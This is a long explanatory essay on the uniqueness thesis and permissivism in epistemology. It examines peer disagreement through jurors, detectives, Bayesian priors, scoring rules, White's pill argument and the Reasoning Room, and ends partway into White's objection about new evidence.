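# The Uniqueness Thesis, Permissivism and Reasonable Disagreement Between Peers

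## What does the uniqueness thesis say?

According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a proposition rational. Suppose two jurors, neither of them stupid or careless, sit through the same trial, and one comes to believe that the defendant is guilty while the other believes that she is innocent. If the thesis is true and the jurors really have the same evidence, they cannot both be rational. Permissivism is the opposing view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational attitude. Many permissivists would count difficult trials among the examples.

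The question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief. Smith's (2023) survey, *Permissivism*, traces the current form of the debate to *Epistemic Permissiveness*, a 2005 paper in which Roger White defended uniqueness. White took the thesis from Richard Feldman's *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, which was then forthcoming and came out in 2007. Both philosophers argued against what many people would call common sense. Gideon Rosen, whom they both quote, thought it obvious that reasonable people can disagree over the same body of evidence, and gave divided juries as an example.

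### What the jurors would have to share

In this debate, an attitude is either belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment, or a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A juror with a credence of 0.95 that the defendant committed the crime is nearly sure of it, while a juror with a credence of 0.5 thinks it as likely as not. A person's total evidence is everything she has to go on. For a juror, that includes her memories and background knowledge as well as what was presented in court.

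This is already a problem for the jury example. Ross (2021) points out in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* that real jurors remember different parts of a trial and bring different experience to it. One juror may have learnt that people who behave as a certain witness did are usually lying. If the other has not, their total evidence differs, and a defender of uniqueness can call both verdicts rational.

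Feldman has a simpler example of the same thing. Early and Late both watch the six o'clock news, which forecasts rain for the next day. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up for the late news and hears a revised forecast of no rain. In the morning they disagree about the weather. Both are reasonable, and nobody finds this puzzling. But suppose Late now tells Early about the revised forecast. It is hard to see how Early could reasonably still expect rain, or how the two could reasonably still disagree. The puzzle about reasonable disagreement arises only once people have shared their evidence.

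It also helps to suppose that neither person is the better judge. Epistemic peers, in Feldman's sense, are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and background information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser notion on which peers need only be equally likely to get the question right, so one person's greater intelligence can make up for the extra time the other spent on the question.

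Conciliationists hold that peers who find out that they disagree should usually each move towards the other's opinion. The strongest form of conciliationism is the equal weight view, which Ballantyne and Coffman (2011), in *Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality*, define as giving a disagreeing peer's attitude precisely as much weight as your own. If your credence is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.3, you would normally both end up at 0.5. On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your original opinion. Uniqueness concerns what a body of evidence supports, not how to react to other people, so it is not a position in this debate. But it is relevant, because if uniqueness is true, two people who disagree on the same evidence have discovered that at least one of them has made a mistake.

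When Feldman asks whether a belief is rational, he is interested only in whether the evidence supports it. He sets aside several other things people might mean by the word. A hostage may have a better chance of surviving if he believes that he will go free, which gives him a practical reason for the belief but no evidence for it. Two travellers who reach a fork that is missing from their map may reasonably pick different roads, but neither is justified in believing that his road is the correct one. And a generally reasonable person can have an unreasonable belief. Smith reports that Nathan Ballantyne uses this last point to suggest that when we call both jurors rational, we may be judging the jurors and not their verdicts.

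Ross goes further and restricts uniqueness to ideal rationality, which means making no mistakes about what the evidence supports. Two people might reach opposite conclusions from the same complicated evidence because each trusts a different expert slightly too much. Ross would allow that both are rational to some degree, perhaps even to the same degree. He denies only that both are ideally rational. This restriction makes uniqueness much easier to believe. It also makes the thesis less harsh, because most of the charitable things people say about their opponents are compatible with it.

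### At most one, or exactly one?

In Feldman's official wording, a body of evidence justifies "at most one proposition out of a competing set", such as one of several rival theories about the dinosaurs, and at most one attitude towards any single proposition. These two claims are closely related, because people who believe rival theories will also, if they are consistent, disbelieve each other's. White's version is only about attitudes, and it is stronger because it holds that, given your total evidence, there is exactly one rational attitude for you to take to any proposition.

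The difference between "at most one" and "exactly one" matters if there are cases in which no attitude is rational. Suppose a runner learns, from a source she has every reason to trust, that she will win tomorrow's race if and only if she does not believe that she will win. If she believes it, she can work out that she will lose, and if she disbelieves it or suspends judgment, she can work out that she will win. Whichever attitude she takes, she has an excellent reason to drop it. Philosophers call this a rational dilemma. If this is a genuine one, White's "exactly one" version is false, but Feldman's "at most one" version is not refuted. The case doesn't support permissivism either, since that requires more than one rational attitude. Ross therefore states uniqueness in the "at most one" form, which seems the fairer way to describe the dispute. Feldman himself did not always keep to that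 form. In a later interview with McGarvey (2011), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, he described the thesis as saying that evidence justifies exactly one attitude.

White's wording also covers credences, which makes the thesis more demanding. Feldman recognises only belief, disbelief and suspension. Two jurors with credences of 0.96 and 0.97 in the defendant's guilt presumably both believe she is guilty, so he would have no objection. If credences count as attitudes, however, at most one of these jurors can be fully rational. Smith notes that the early defences of uniqueness, including White's 2005 paper, concentrate on belief, disbelief and suspension, but that most defenders have also endorsed the version for credences.

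### Varieties of permissivism

Uniqueness covers every proposition and every body of evidence, so a single permissive case, in which the same evidence makes more than one attitude rational, would refute it. Permissivists need only one such case, so they can agree, to take Smith's example, that there is only one rational opinion about whether a fair coin will land tails. Uniqueness therefore seems riskier, especially for credences. It seems doubtful, for example, that there is only one rational credence in the proposition that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. A defender of uniqueness can reply that the one rational attitude in such a case is spread over a range, say from 0.4 to 0.6, but then has to defend spread-out credences, which are themselves controversial. Permissivists also have to explain why certain bodies of evidence are permissive and others aren't. And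 if one unusual case refuted uniqueness, we would still learn very little from it about juries.

Permissivists make such a weak claim that it leaves room for different versions, and it is easy to attack one version and think one has answered another. Jackson and LaFore point out in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* that a philosopher might accept credal permissivism, which allows different credences on the same evidence, without accepting belief permissivism, which allows different beliefs. Versions also differ in how far apart the rational attitudes can be. Extreme permissivism allows belief and disbelief on the same evidence, as in the story of the two jurors, while moderate permissivism allows only smaller differences, such as belief and suspension, or two neighbouring credences.

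Interpersonal permissivism is the claim that different people may rationally differ on the same evidence. Intrapersonal permissivism is the claim that a single person may have several rational options on her evidence. The intrapersonal claim implies the interpersonal one, because if one juror could rationally reach either conclusion, two jurors with her evidence could rationally reach different ones. The converse is not obvious. Each juror's epistemic standards, her way of moving from evidence to attitudes, might settle the answer for her, and the two jurors might have different standards. Ross observes that White's wording of the uniqueness thesis can be read as ruling out both claims or only the intrapersonal one. Dogramaci and Horowitz, in *An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016), state explicitly that two subjects with the same total evidence cannot rationally hold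 different views.

Smith reports that most philosophers who base permissivism on different ways of approaching the evidence accept only the interpersonal version. Philosophers still dispute whether that position is tenable, and *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) presents two arguments that it isn't. One turns a reasonable disagreement between peers into a case in which a single person could reasonably take either side. The other is based on theoretical virtues, the qualities that make one theory better than another, which can be just as hard for one person to rank against each other as for two people.

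The remaining distinction concerns what people in a permissive case can know about it. In an acknowledged permissive case, someone holds a rational attitude and also rationally believes that a rival attitude is rational on the same evidence. An unacknowledged case is permissive too, but nobody in it can recognize this while keeping a rational opinion. The distinction matters because the charge that permissivism makes belief arbitrary applies to people who know that they had another rational option.

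### Two questions about peers

Feldman came to the subject through a course he taught on religion and rationality. The theists and atheists in his class argued with each other, and most of them concluded that reasonable people can disagree about such things. To work out what this could mean, he split it into two questions. Q1 is whether epistemic peers who have shared their evidence can have a reasonable disagreement, one in which each side's belief is justified. Q2 is whether the peers can reasonably keep their own beliefs while also thinking that the other side is reasonable. The students' tolerance requires a yes to Q2, because it is not enough for a theist and an atheist both to be reasonable if each has to regard the other as confused.

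Feldman counts two people as disagreeing only when one believes a proposition and the other disbelieves it, so Q1 is about extreme, interpersonal permissivism. If uniqueness is true and both people have the same evidence, the answer to Q1 is no. But the answer could be no even if uniqueness is false. Suppose a body of evidence can at most permit one juror to believe a proposition and another to suspend judgment. Then some cases are permissive, but there are still no reasonable disagreements in Feldman's sense. Q2 adds the requirement that each side acknowledge the other's belief as reasonable. Someone could answer yes to Q1 and no to Q2 by holding that each side is justified in its belief and also justified, though mistaken, in thinking the other side unreasonable. Feldman answers no to both.

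### Lefty and Righty

His main support for uniqueness is a story about a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did. They are the only suspects, and she knows that only one of them can be guilty. It might seem that she could reasonably choose to believe either one did it. If that were right, two detectives with the same file could make opposite choices and each could admit that the other was being reasonable.

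Feldman thinks that this gets the case badly wrong. Any evidence against Lefty is also evidence for Righty's innocence, and vice versa, so the detective has one body of evidence that favours neither man, rather than two good cases to pick from. She should therefore suspend judgment. It makes no difference which half of the evidence reached her first. If she began with the material on Lefty, she may have been right to believe him guilty at the time, but already having that belief gives her no reason to keep it once the material on Righty arrives.

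He is surely right about the case as described. Assuming that one of the two men must have done it, the detective should have a credence of 0.5 in each man's guilt, and it would be odd to prefer 0.8 for Lefty. It is much less clear how the case could support a thesis about all evidence. Permissivists already accept that plenty of cases have only one rational answer, and a case with perfectly balanced evidence is a natural candidate.

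Feldman has a more general argument. He says that if the detective believes Lefty is guilty, she can infer that Righty is not, and so cannot also think it reasonable to conclude that Righty is guilty. But a false belief can be reasonable. Late thinks Early's belief about the rain is false, but can easily see why Early holds it. Unlike Early and Late, the detectives have the same evidence, so the argument must rely on the idea that evidence which justifies one person in believing Righty innocent cannot justify anyone else in believing him guilty. That may be true, but it is what an extreme permissivist denies.

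Feldman also considers a harder case, in which the evidence is mixed and not balanced in advance. Lefty has embezzled money from the firm, and Righty is suspected of having had an affair. Two detectives have the same facts but weigh them differently, since one thinks embezzlement is the better sign of guilt and the other thinks the affair is. Feldman replies that the weightings need reasons too. If the detectives have such reasons, they can discuss them and settle which factor matters more, and if they have none, they should admit that they have no good basis for their conclusions.

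This is a fair thing to say to a detective who just has a feeling about embezzlers. It works less well against two detectives who can both give reasons for their weightings, because those reasons may be as mixed as the original evidence, and the detectives could still weigh them differently after a full and honest discussion. Feldman might say that they should suspend judgment until someone produces a better reason, which sounds sensible enough for belief and disbelief. But it is harder to find a neutral position with credences. A credence of 0.5 in each suspect's guilt treats the embezzlement and the affair as equally strong evidence, and that weighting needs a reason as much as the others do. The detective in the original story had such a reason, because Feldman stipulated that the evidence against the two men was equally strong.

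## How could the same evidence make different opinions rational?

Permissivists usually begin with examples like Rosen's divided jury. Rosen's other well-known example is the dispute among paleontologists about what killed the dinosaurs. He admits that most of them might be irrational but sees no need to think so, because thoughtful people can study the same evidence carefully and still disagree. Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) adds disputes about acupuncture and the existence of God.

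Real jurors rarely have exactly the same evidence, and Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2010 that the same is true of people in general. Schoenfield doubts that this explains the paleontologists' dispute. They may have grown up in different places and shop at different grocery stores, but the relevant evidence is mostly in books and papers that all of them can read. She also thinks this kind of explanation makes it hard to say who knows more about a subject. We trust a paleontologist over a philosopher about dinosaurs because the paleontologist has more relevant evidence. If the layout of Ohio grocery stores could be relevant too, a philosopher who had shopped in enough of them might have just as much, which is absurd.

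The point about grocery stores is less convincing than it looks, because evidence can be relevant and still count for very little. The paleontologist would still have much better evidence than the philosopher, even if he had a few minor pieces that she lacked. The point about books and papers is stronger, because someone who has handled fossils for twenty years has presumably seen things that no paper describes. This may explain some of her disagreements with colleagues, though it would be odd if it explained all of them.

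Ballantyne suggested in a 2018 paper that we may be judging the people in these examples and not their beliefs, and this is harder to dismiss. Smith explains that authors encourage this by describing the people as thoughtful and competent. Rosen calls them "thoughtful and otherwise rational investigators", but such people can still misjudge the evidence about dinosaurs. So the examples don't settle much by themselves, though they would support permissivism better if permissivists could explain how one body of evidence makes two opinions rational.

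### The twenty-eighth raven

Some permissivists argue that uniqueness is too exacting to be true. Suppose you see one black raven after another. Schoenfield points out that, if uniqueness is true, there must be some number of ravens at which it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. If that number is 28, it is hard to see what ability would let a rational person recognise that 27 were too few. Reasoning well involves abilities such as recognising good arguments and noticing which facts support a theory, and these seem too coarse to pick out an exact number.

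Credences make the problem worse. Schoenfield doubts that principles such as "infer to the best explanation" could determine one exact credence that, for example, there are more than three hundred elephants. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would, and Schoenfield thinks he failed. Without such principles, defenders of uniqueness may have to accept a great many unexplained facts about which credences are correct.

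The reply that the one rational credence may be a range doesn't remove the problem, because a range has two exact ends, and it is no easier to explain why it should stop at 0.6 than at 0.61. It also makes uniqueness stricter in one respect, since anyone with a single credence of 0.5 would be making a mistake.

A better reply for a defender of uniqueness is that permissivists have boundaries of their own. If they say that anyone who has seen between 20 and 40 black ravens may either believe or suspend judgment, they have to explain why belief was irrational after 19. They will probably say that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain, but a defender of uniqueness can say the same about a boundary at 28. It can be unclear which attitude is rational even when only one is. The complaint still has some force against uniqueness about exact credences, but less against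 uniqueness about belief.

### Jurors with different priors

Subjective Bayesianism, one of the theories that Schoenfield counts as permissive, offers a precise account of how two people could differ. Bayesians hold that a rational person has prior credences and revises them by a rule called conditionalization. Her new credence in a proposition should equal the credence she previously had in it on the supposition that the evidence is true. The rule is easiest to apply with odds:

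odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if guilty ÷ probability of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose two jurors, Ines and Tom, agree that the evidence at a trial favours guilt by 4 to 1, meaning that it is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if she is innocent. Ines has a prior credence of 0.5 in guilt, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which gives her a credence of 0.8. Tom has a prior credence of 0.2, so his odds go from 1:4 to 4:4, which gives him a credence of 0.5. Neither has miscalculated, yet Ines may well believe that the defendant is guilty, while Tom should suspend judgment. A juror with a prior of 0.05 would finish at about 0.17 and would probably believe that the defendant is innocent. If all three priors are rational, this is a case of extreme permissivism.

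More evidence would bring Ines and Tom closer together. Another independent piece of the same strength would raise her credence to about 0.94 and his to 0.8. So if permissive cases come from different priors, we should expect to find the large differences where the evidence is weak or mixed, at least among people who agree about how strong each piece of evidence is.

An objective Bayesian would accept all of this arithmetic but deny that both priors are rational. If Tom chose 0.2 because he knows that five people had a key to the house and has no reason to suspect one more than another, his prior is sensible, but it rests on evidence that Ines either lacks or has ignored. If Tom has no such information, the objective Bayesian will say that rationality itself determines where to start, and that at most one of the two jurors started there. Chris Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2013) notes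 that the distinction between permissive and impermissive Bayesians mirrors the one between subjective and objective Bayesians.

Objective Bayesians have difficulty saying what the correct prior is. A traditional answer is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. If the possibilities are that the defendant is guilty or that she is innocent, her guilt gets a probability of one half. If they are that she, her brother or a stranger did it, her guilt gets one third. The objective Bayesian therefore needs a rule for dividing up the possibilities, and no such rule has won general acceptance. That doesn't show that both jurors' priors are rational. The calculation explains how permissive cases arise if more than one prior is rational, but permissivists still need a reason to think that more than one is.

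### Believing truths and avoiding errors

On his *Online Papers* page, Thomas Kelly says that "Evidence Can Be Permissive" replies to White by arguing that evidence doesn't always single out one rational attitude for everybody. One argument in it starts from William James's observation that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. These goals conflict, because someone who believed everything would miss no truths but make an enormous number of errors, while someone who believed nothing would avoid all errors but miss every truth. Kelly suggests that there may be no single rational way to balance the two. Horowitz (2017) says in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* that Kelly presents this as a plausible route to permissivism without fully endorsing it.

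A simple scoring scheme shows how the argument works for belief. Let a true belief score 1, a false belief score minus *w*, and suspension score 0. The number *w* measures how bad a person thinks an error is, compared with how good it is to believe a truth. If her credence in a proposition is *c*, her expected score for believing it is

*c* − *w*(1 − *c*),

which is greater than 0 when *c* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). So a juror with *w* = 2 should believe whatever she finds more than two-thirds likely, while a juror with *w* = 9 should hold out for more than 0.9. Suppose both have a credence of 0.8 in the defendant's guilt. For the bolder juror the expected score of believing is 0.4, so she believes. For the cautious juror it is −1, so he suspends judgment.

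This is a good argument for a fairly modest conclusion. The two jurors agree about how likely it is that the defendant did it (they have the same credence) and differ only about whether that is likely enough for belief. Someone who accepts uniqueness for credences could therefore accept the whole argument.

The argument also doesn't make both belief and disbelief rational on the same evidence, as long as *w* is at least 1 for everyone. Believing the defendant guilty then requires a credence above 0.5, and believing her innocent requires a credence below 0.5, so two people with the same credence can't rationally hold opposite beliefs. (A value below 1 would be strange anyway, since someone with a credence of 0.5 would expect to gain either by believing her guilty or by believing her innocent.) *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* defends Moderate Uniqueness, which says only that the same evidence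 can't make both belief and disbelief rational, and the scoring argument doesn't threaten that view. Feldman wouldn't even say that these two jurors disagree.

Horowitz reports that Kelly used to find the argument plausible only for belief, but came to think that it works just as well for credences. In her version of his example, two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win. The other cares more about avoiding errors and has a credence of 0.6. Kelly would be inclined to call both reasonable, given their different goals.

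Horowitz argues that differences in goals can't do this. Suppose we penalise a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. A person whose credence is 0.7 can work out what penalty she should expect for having some other credence *x* instead:

0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*².

This is lowest when *x* is 0.7, so she expects no other credence to do better than the one she has. Philosophers call scoring rules with this feature strictly proper. There are many of them, and they differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors, so people who balance James's two goals differently could use different ones. But whichever rule a person uses, she will expect to do best by keeping her present credence until new evidence arrives and then conditionalizing, so her goals make no difference to her credence. If two people look at the same polls and end up at 0.7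 and 0.6, they must have had different priors. Maybe one thought that early leads tend to last and the other thought that a lot can happen in six months.

A permissivist could choose a scoring rule without this feature, but with bad results. If the penalty is simply the distance from the truth, someone with a credence of 0.7 in a Democratic victory will expect the lowest penalty from a credence of 1. She would become certain of the victory without having learnt anything, and conditionalizing on later polls could never make her less certain. Horowitz also finds it incoherent to have one credence while regarding another as more accurate, and this seems right. Horowitz considers a more limited role for goals, in which an evil scientist is about to change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets you choose. Which is better can depend on which strictly proper rule you use. But ordinary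 disagreements about elections don't restrict your choice of credence in this way.

The best reply on Kelly's behalf is that goals matter earlier, when people choose their priors. They can't choose by expected penalty, since calculating it requires credences, but their attitude to risk could settle the choice. Ben Levinstein had mentioned that a credence near 0.5 can't be badly wrong but gives up the chance of being very accurate. Later work on epistemic risk, especially Richard Pettigrew's, uses such attitudes to select priors. One such rule, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the best and worst possible results, with more weight on the best for people willing to take more risk. Under the squared penalty, a juror who gives the best result a weight of at most one half should start at 0.5, like Ines. A juror who gives it a weight of 0.8 may start at 0.2, like Tom.

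So attitudes to risk can produce different priors, and through them different credences on the same evidence. But Tom's attitude to risk would also have allowed a prior of 0.8, which has the same best and worst results as 0.2, and the trial would then have raised his credence to about 0.94. His attitude to risk explains why he didn't start in the middle, but not why he started out thinking the defendant innocent. Horowitz worries instead that this approach has people use one decision rule to choose their priors and another for the rest of their lives, whereas our practical values guide all our choices in the same way. She does allow that belief might be sensitive to James's goals even if credence isn't, and the argument is most convincing when applied to belief.

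### Which way does the evidence point?

One of White's objections to extreme permissivism would apply however the different opinions came about. It is rational to believe only what your evidence supports. Evidence that supports a proposition can't also support its negation, since whatever counts in favour of one counts against the other. So the same evidence can't make it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and also rational to believe that she is innocent.

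Schoenfield answers that what a body of evidence supports depends on a person's epistemic standards. On her account, people regard their own standards as conducive to truth, meaning they are confident that using them will lead to high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. She relies on this in her reply to White's example of belief-inducing pills, which he uses to argue that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose Anna believes a proposition and Bob disbelieves it on the same evidence. White seems to imagine a single measure of support, by which the evidence would have to favor both the proposition and its negation. Schoenfield holds that the evidence can support Anna's belief under her rational standards and Bob's disbelief under his, but never both under the same set of standards.

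The jurors with different priors are a literal example of this. The evidence at their trial multiplied every juror's odds on guilt by 4, including those of the juror who ended with a probability of 0.17. If "supports" means "makes more probable", the evidence supported guilt, not innocence, for all of them. If "supports" means "makes probable enough to believe", what the evidence supported depended on each juror's prior, and for a Bayesian a person's priors are part of her standards. White's premise is true on the first meaning, but his conclusion would follow only on the second, where he has to assume that everyone should start with the same priors.

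White can still ask why we should think that more than one set of standards is rational. Somebody who took every black raven as a sign that the next would be white might be confident that their standards lead to the truth, but those standards would be irrational. Schoenfield answers that the principles of rationality are general. They determine what kinds of consideration count in favour of what kinds of hypothesis, which is enough to rule out the raven-watcher's standards, but they leave some freedom about how much weight each consideration gets. She finds support in Rosen, who describes an imaginary group called the Bedrockers and says that if they are unreasonable, it should be possible to locate their mistake. It is fair to ask this of someone who accuses others of irrationality. But people can make mistakes that nobody can identify, so failing to find one is only modest evidence that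 the Bedrockers are rational.

### The cat in the box

In 2015, Matthew Kopec proposed a counterexample to uniqueness that doesn't depend on different priors, goals or standards. A scientist has a reliable mind-reading device and will watch its output for five minutes. He will then put a cat in a box if and only if you came to believe during that time that he would. You know all this. You will therefore be right if you come to believe that he will put the cat in the box, and also if you come to believe that he won't. Kopec concludes that either belief would be rational. Thomas Raleigh's *Another argument against uniqueness* (2017) uses similar cases and explicitly states the underlying principle, which is roughly that if you know your belief would be true, you are permitted to have it.

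Smith mentions the reply that you should suspend judgment, because knowing what would happen if you believed something is no evidence that it will happen. However, if you suspend judgment for the full five minutes and notice that you have, you can work out that there will be no cat. A better reply may be that once you have formed a belief and are aware of it, you have evidence that someone with the opposite belief lacks. Each of you would then have the one attitude that your own total evidence supports. This doesn't settle which belief to form in the first place, and Kopec may be right that either will do. Ross thinks that four of five alleged counterexamples to uniqueness fail and that a slight change to the thesis would accommodate the fifth.

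Even if Kopec is right, his example does little to help defend Rosen's jurors. Either belief about the cat is safe because the belief determines whether the cat goes in the box, but a juror's belief has no effect on who committed the crime.

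## If another opinion is just as rational, is it arbitrary to keep your own?

Ines and Tom heard the same evidence and agree about its strength, but her prior credence in the defendant's guilt was 0.5 and his was 0.2. Suppose both priors are rational and both jurors know this. Feldman thinks people can take a starting point for granted until they learn about the alternatives, but after that "you need a reason to prefer one over the other". Without a reason, he thinks, Ines and Tom are like the travellers at the unmapped fork, who may have to pick a road but shouldn't believe it is the correct one.

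In *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, Titelbaum and Kopec describe two ways of answering him. A permissivist can say that Ines has a reason that isn't evidence, such as her goals as an inquirer. This doesn't help Tom much, because his attitude to risk would have suited a prior of 0.8 just as well as 0.2. Alternatively, a permissivist can deny that Ines needs a reason, since she uses her epistemic standards to assess reasons. This answer is more promising, but it can sound like a refusal to discuss the matter, and White argued that it has absurd results.

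### Reasoning and taking a pill

White's best-known argument, as Smith sets it out, begins with a case in which you have no evidence about some proposition. You have two pills, one that will make you believe the proposition and one that will make you disbelieve it. You swallow one at random and find yourself believing. If you remember how you got the belief, you have to admit that it is as likely to be false as true, so you should suspend judgment. Someone who formed ten beliefs this way, on unrelated questions, would have 1 chance in 1,024 of being right about all of them.

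Now suppose that you do have evidence, and you know it permits both belief and disbelief. You think it over and end up believing. White says that you had "no better chance of forming a true belief" than the pills would have given you. The evidence permitted both answers, so something else must have settled which one you reached, and White assumes that this other factor has no connection with the truth. You should then admit, again, that your belief is as likely to be false as true. Nobody can coherently keep a belief while admitting this. White concludes that permissivism is false, because it approves of an incoherent state of mind.

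The argument works only against extreme permissivism. The bold and cautious jurors both thought guilt 80% likely, so the bold one's belief was nothing like a coin toss. The argument also needs someone to acknowledge that a case is permissive, so some philosophers, including Stewart Cohen, allow permissive cases but deny that anyone can rationally acknowledge one. This avoids the problem but has a serious drawback. Feldman's students wanted to call each other reasonable, and it would be strange if they stopped being reasonable once they recognized that they both were.

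Schoenfield accepts acknowledged cases but replies that taking a pill and reasoning look equally good only to a neutral observer. The person choosing isn't neutral, because she expects her own standards to lead her to the truth. A pill that changed only her belief could leave her with one that conflicts with those standards. If the pill changed her standards too, it would give her ones she doesn't now expect to be as reliable as her own. Either way, she would rather look at the evidence than take a pill.

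With squared error as the penalty, Ines expects a penalty of 0.16 for her own credence of 0.8 and 0.25 for Tom's credence of 0.5. Tom expects 0.25 for his own and 0.34 for hers. Each can therefore call the other rational and still expect to be more accurate. But Ines would expect the same if she had got her credence from a pill, so this doesn't settle whether she should keep it after learning that a different one would have been just as rational.

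Ye (2019) reports a similar complaint from defenders of uniqueness, who say the appeal to standards only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. Schoenfield admits that people can't justify trusting their own standards without relying on those standards. But she thinks defenders of uniqueness are no better off, because they have to rely on their own standards to explain why the one rational set of standards is theirs.

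She is right about that, but the two sides aren't in quite the same position. A defender of uniqueness doesn't have to admit that the rival standards are just as rational as hers. If her standards seem rational on many other questions, she can also attribute this to a general ability, which gives her some reason to trust them on this one. Schoenfield concedes in a footnote that a permissivist can't always argue this way. Rationality doesn't explain why Ines would have the more accurate of two rational sets of standards, so if she does, it is "sheer luck". Schoenfield sees this as part of permissivism, not an objection to it. Still, it is uncomfortable to be confident that you were lucky when you have no independent evidence of it.

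### Two graduate schools

Luck plays a more obvious role in another of White's examples. A student wants to know whether some claim is true. She already has all the evidence but doesn't know what to make of it. At MIT she would learn standards that lead from this evidence to belief, and at Berkeley she would learn standards that lead to disbelief. If both sets of standards are rational, she might as well choose a school for some unrelated reason, such as the weather. Once she has enrolled at MIT, she knows that she will soon rationally believe the claim, so it seems she could just believe it now, which is absurd. White thinks that she will be no better placed to answer the question after her degree than before.

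Schoenfield's version of the story comes from a real example. The philosopher G. A. Cohen reflected that he accepted a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, truths that depend on meaning alone and all others) because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

The suggestion that the student should already believe the claim relies on a principle called Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. According to Reflection, if you know that you will later hold some attitude rationally, without having lost any information, you should hold it now. The rationale is that your later self will be better informed, so you should treat her as an expert. Schoenfield replies that a permissivist shouldn't defer even to an expert who weighs evidence differently from her. An atheist may think that the local priest knows far more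 about the Bible and still not trust the priest's view on whether Jesus performed miracles. Schoenfield therefore restricts the principle to cases in which your later self will have the same standards as you. The student's standards are going to change, so the restricted principle doesn't require her to believe the claim yet.

This explains why she shouldn't believe the claim before she goes, but not why she should be happy with her belief afterwards. Schoenfield summarizes her position as "don't take the pill, but if you do, don't worry about having taken it". She argues that the worry is misplaced because it would apply equally to someone whom no teacher or community had influenced. She imagines a perfectly rational man, alone in a cave, who concludes that God exists from evidence that would also have permitted atheism. If he had to set aside his reasoning and his standards before estimating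 his chance of being right, he would have no grounds for confidence either. So a rule that required this of everyone would eliminate such permissive cases. That seems correct, but anyone who finds the rule attractive can treat it as a reason to give up permissivism.

In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec give the simpler reply that the student knows more than the people already at the two schools. She knows what each school's standards would lead her to believe, while they may know nothing about the other school. A permissivist can therefore say that she should suspend judgment even though a believer at MIT and a disbeliever at Berkeley are both rational. This reply is consistent, but it defends the believer and the disbeliever only if they are unaware of each other.

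Smith reports a worry of David Christensen's about Schoenfield's whole approach. If Ines thinks that Tom's credence is rational but less accurate than hers, she seems to be claiming that she has some way of getting accurate opinions other than responding rationally to the evidence. If a doctor told you that her colleague had the same information about your scan and had interpreted it perfectly rationally, but that her own diagnosis was more likely to be correct, you would want to know what else she was basing it on. Smith adds that if rational people must regard their own standards as the most reliable, they can never rationally come to doubt them. I think both objections are serious. Permissivists would be better off with a reply that didn't require everyone to think their own standards are the best.

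### Ten people in a room

White doesn't object to luck as such. He once learnt that Hume was born in 1711 by opening a random book at a random page, and he sees nothing wrong with that belief. Titelbaum and Kopec suggest that he tolerates luck in getting evidence because he thinks evidence usually leads to the truth. They reply that most rational methods of reasoning may usually lead to the truth as well. If so, it needn't matter which of them you happened to pick up.

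Their main example is the Reasoning Room. You are in a room with nine other people, who have the same evidence as you but different methods of reasoning. The group receives a series of hypotheses, and each person concludes that the evidence supports either the hypothesis or its negation. Every time, nine people agree and are right, while the tenth reaches the opposite conclusion. Nobody can predict who will dissent, but in the long run each person dissents one time in ten and so is right 90% of the time.

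Titelbaum and Kopec say that everyone, including the odd one out, may rationally believe whatever their own method leads them to. You then know that two people in the room rationally hold opposite views on the same evidence, and that you may be one of them. By White's reasoning, your belief should have an even chance of being true, but it has a 90% chance. If the odd one out is chosen at random each time, you have about a 35% chance of being right about ten hypotheses in a row, compared with about 0.1% for someone who forms beliefs by taking pills.

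They think White was wrong to infer, from the fact that both answers are rational, that a rational person is equally likely to reach either. They compare this to learning that a bin contains at least one red jellybean and at least one green one, and concluding that a random bean has an even chance of being red. The chance depends on what else is in the bin. It also doesn't matter if people got their methods by chance, because if somebody shuffled the ten methods and dealt them out again, everyone in the room would still be right 90% of the time.

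The example also avoids Christensen's worry. You only have to think that you are probably in the majority this time, not that your method is better than anyone else's. So you have an excellent reason to trust your own starting point, though not the reason to prefer it that Feldman asked for.

A defender of uniqueness can still deny that the room is a permissive case. Once you have reached a conclusion, you know something about your own reasoning that the others may not know. Since you are right 90% of the time, the fact that you reached this conclusion is evidence for it, much like the reading on a reliable thermometer. The odd one out has reached a different conclusion, and so has different total evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec object that a person who misjudged what her evidence supports could then add the misjudgment to her evidence and make it support the conclusion she wrongly drew. This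 does sound like cheating, but much less so when she knows her track record, which is what makes her belief seem so reasonable in the first place. The room may therefore not refute uniqueness. It still answers the pill argument well, because it describes how people could differ rationally and each be far more likely right than wrong.

How much this helps with real disputes depends on how rational people's opinions divide. If they split evenly between belief and disbelief on some question, half of them are wrong about it, however reliable they are about other things. Titelbaum and Kopec's real-life example is groups of climate scientists who use different methods and make different predictions, but all seem generally reliable. The theists and atheists in Feldman's class had no comparable record of reliability. White's comparison with pills fails as a general argument, but it is still troubling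 for evenly divided cases, which are often the ones permissivists most want to call reasonable.

### Why not ignore the next piece of evidence?

White also argued that permissivists can't explain why people should respond to new evidence. Suppose Ines and Tom hear a second piece of evidence as strong as the first, which should raise her credence from 0.8 to about 0.94 and his from 0.5 to 0.8. Permissivists must then explain why Ines may not stay at 0.8, since Tom is now rational to have that credence. She would have it too if she had shared his doubts earlier, and she would have been no less rational.

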